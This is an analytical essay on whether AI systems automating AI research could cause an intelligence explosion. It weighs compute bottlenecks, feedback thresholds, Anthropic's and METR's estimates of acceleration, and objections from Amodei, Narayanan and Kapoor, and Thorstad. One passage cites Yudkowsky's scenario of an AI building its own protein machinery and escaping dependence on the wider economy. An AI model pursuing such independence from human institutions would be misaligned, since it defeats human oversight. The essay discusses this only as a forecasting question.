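Much of the delay in AI research comes from waiting for training runs. Suppose a full-size run uses 1,000 times as much computing power as a small test. If small tests reliably show which ideas will work at full size, a laboratory can try 1,000 ideas with the computing power of one large run. Otherwise, it has to relearn much of the subject at each scale.

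Scaling laws are evidence that large training runs are predictable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computing power. This trend shows how performance improves with size, but not whether a new idea that helps a small model will help a large one equally.

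Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the value of new methods depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, that would be a factor of 8 for small models and 98 for the largest. A laboratory that judged those methods only by small tests would have greatly underestimated some of them.

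Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme hypothetical case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training, and suppose that a model's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 400. In this case, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms and gain nothing from them until they had more chips.

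Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result came from small models and did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

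AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while final training runs used 10 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 per cent or less.

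Economists disagree about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the price of researchers relative to computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Yudkowsky argues that fast researchers would switch to smaller experiments. His argument is strong if small experiments are informative, which depends on how compressible AI research is. If full-size tests are necessary, the pace of progress depends on how quickly laboratories can buy chips, and the world's supply of chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

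### Does each improvement lead to another?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one:

- **Return to research:** how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this at 1.
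- **Effect of better algorithms on capability:** a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index, which gives a value of 6.5.
- **Effect of capability on research:** how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this well.

The product exceeds one only if each extra point makes research more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. At that threshold, the gain in research productivity makes the algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly one more point, and so on.

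The researchers estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, but even a gain of 9 per cent per point would leave the feedback too weak to sustain itself.

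AI feedback too weak to cause an explosion could still more than double the long-run effect of new staff and chips. At 9 per cent, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.35 of another, and the series adds up to about 2.4 points. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

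The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the benefit was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues think moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

Reaching it might produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, for example in making existing code run faster. In one standard test of this skill, the average speed-up that Anthropic's models achieved on a training program rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs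 four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### What Anthropic's figures show

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calculated both figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

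If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the true effect could be larger. That September, Anthropic found that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration.

A later outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a higher figure. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, and concluded in a report of 5 November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research,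 but is very unsure of that share.

| Measure of Anthropic's speed | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | about 4 times | Median estimate by 130 staff |
| Speed of own work with the latest model, October 2026 | up to 12 times | Some staff, in informal polls |
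| Progress in model capability, October 2026 | about 2 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

We would expect the gap between the last two rows if some of the work cannot be sped up. If everyone worked 12 times faster and progress only doubled, about 45 per cent of the original time would have to be unaffected. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. But staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the survey had a small sample and because of how it framed the questions.

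METR's figure has weaknesses too. The index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics. Globaia reports that METR's estimate is higher than the one in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

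Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing it could have shown other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the result. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes this as a general problem, because nearly all evidence about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to publish.

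Even if progress has doubled, this doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, because the weaker feedback in Cunningham's estimate could eventually have an effect of about that size. METR also found that Claude still acts mostly as an assistant and cannot make the most important contributions to training on its own, although METR thinks progress could accelerate further.

### Limits outside the data centre

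Scientists who use AI still spend much of their time on work that AI does little to shorten. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Collecting data takes 28.6 per cent of researchers' working time but makes up only 11.5 per cent of the sessions. If AI made everything except data collection instantaneous, research would go at most 3.5 times faster. To exceed that, AI would have to reduce the amount of data scientists need or automate the laboratories that produce it.

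In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five limits on what more intelligence can achieve. More efficient learning would relax some of these limits more than others.

| Amodei's limit | Example | Would cheaper learning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow | Only if a quick test can replace a slow one |
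| Need for data | Physicists lack measurements at very high energies | Yes, if a few results can settle the question |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict | Only if averages or approximations are enough |
| Constraints from people | Laws, clinical trial rules and habits | Very little |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Amodei still expected AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. That is roughly ten times the normal pace, which is possible only if no more than a tenth of the usual time cannot be shortened. He also argued that AI would gradually get around many of the limits, for example by developing better experimental methods. If so, f would shrink over the years.

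People who expect an even faster explosion can answer that these limits don't determine how long the delays must be. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that a learner always needs some experience, but points out that gaining it could take three days rather than three decades. The disagreement about data and complexity is therefore largely about how compressible the world is, and the answer probably differs between subjects, as it has so far between predicting protein shapes and predicting the effects of combined gene changes.

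The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that businesses, hospitals and governments usually take decades to adopt a major technology, because they have to reorganise their work and avoid dangerous mistakes. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. The Metaculus results from summer 2026, in which the best bots matched professional forecasters, are consistent with that prediction so far.

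The best reply to the objection about slow adoption is that an intelligence explosion needs only a few organisations to adopt AI quickly, and AI companies already have. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025 and more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that an AI which built its own machinery from proteins, as in his explosion scenario, would no longer need the rest of the economy. This would bypass slow institutions only if the AI could learn enough biology without the laboratories and trials they control, so the dispute about adoption can become one about how compressible biology is.

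In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that progress will slow because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad accepts that AI could handle a growing body of knowledge better than people can, but he says the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so an AI researcher would face it too.

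Yudkowsky blames much of the slowdown on human bureaucracies and on every newborn having to learn everything from the beginning. The chip industry suggests a better reply, which is that more research effort can make up for falling research productivity. Chips kept improving at a steady rate for decades while productivity fell, because companies kept spending more on research. AI systems could supply much more research effort. Cunningham's threshold also allows for ideas becoming harder to find, because it uses the rate at which algorithms have improved in response to extra effort. Thorstad's argument therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it does mean that AI must add research effort faster than the problems get harder.

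Falling productivity can also mean that people are collecting results one at a time because nobody has found the rule behind them. That was true of protein shapes before AlphaFold. Thorstad's argument would be weaker if many other fields also contained undiscovered rules. But in drug research, a better rule for choosing molecules would not shorten the trials that follow.

Money and politics could slow AI research even if learning took very little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment, and that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger training runs. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. A method that learned as much with a tenth of the computing power would make such cancellations less important, though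 companies might use the savings to train larger models.
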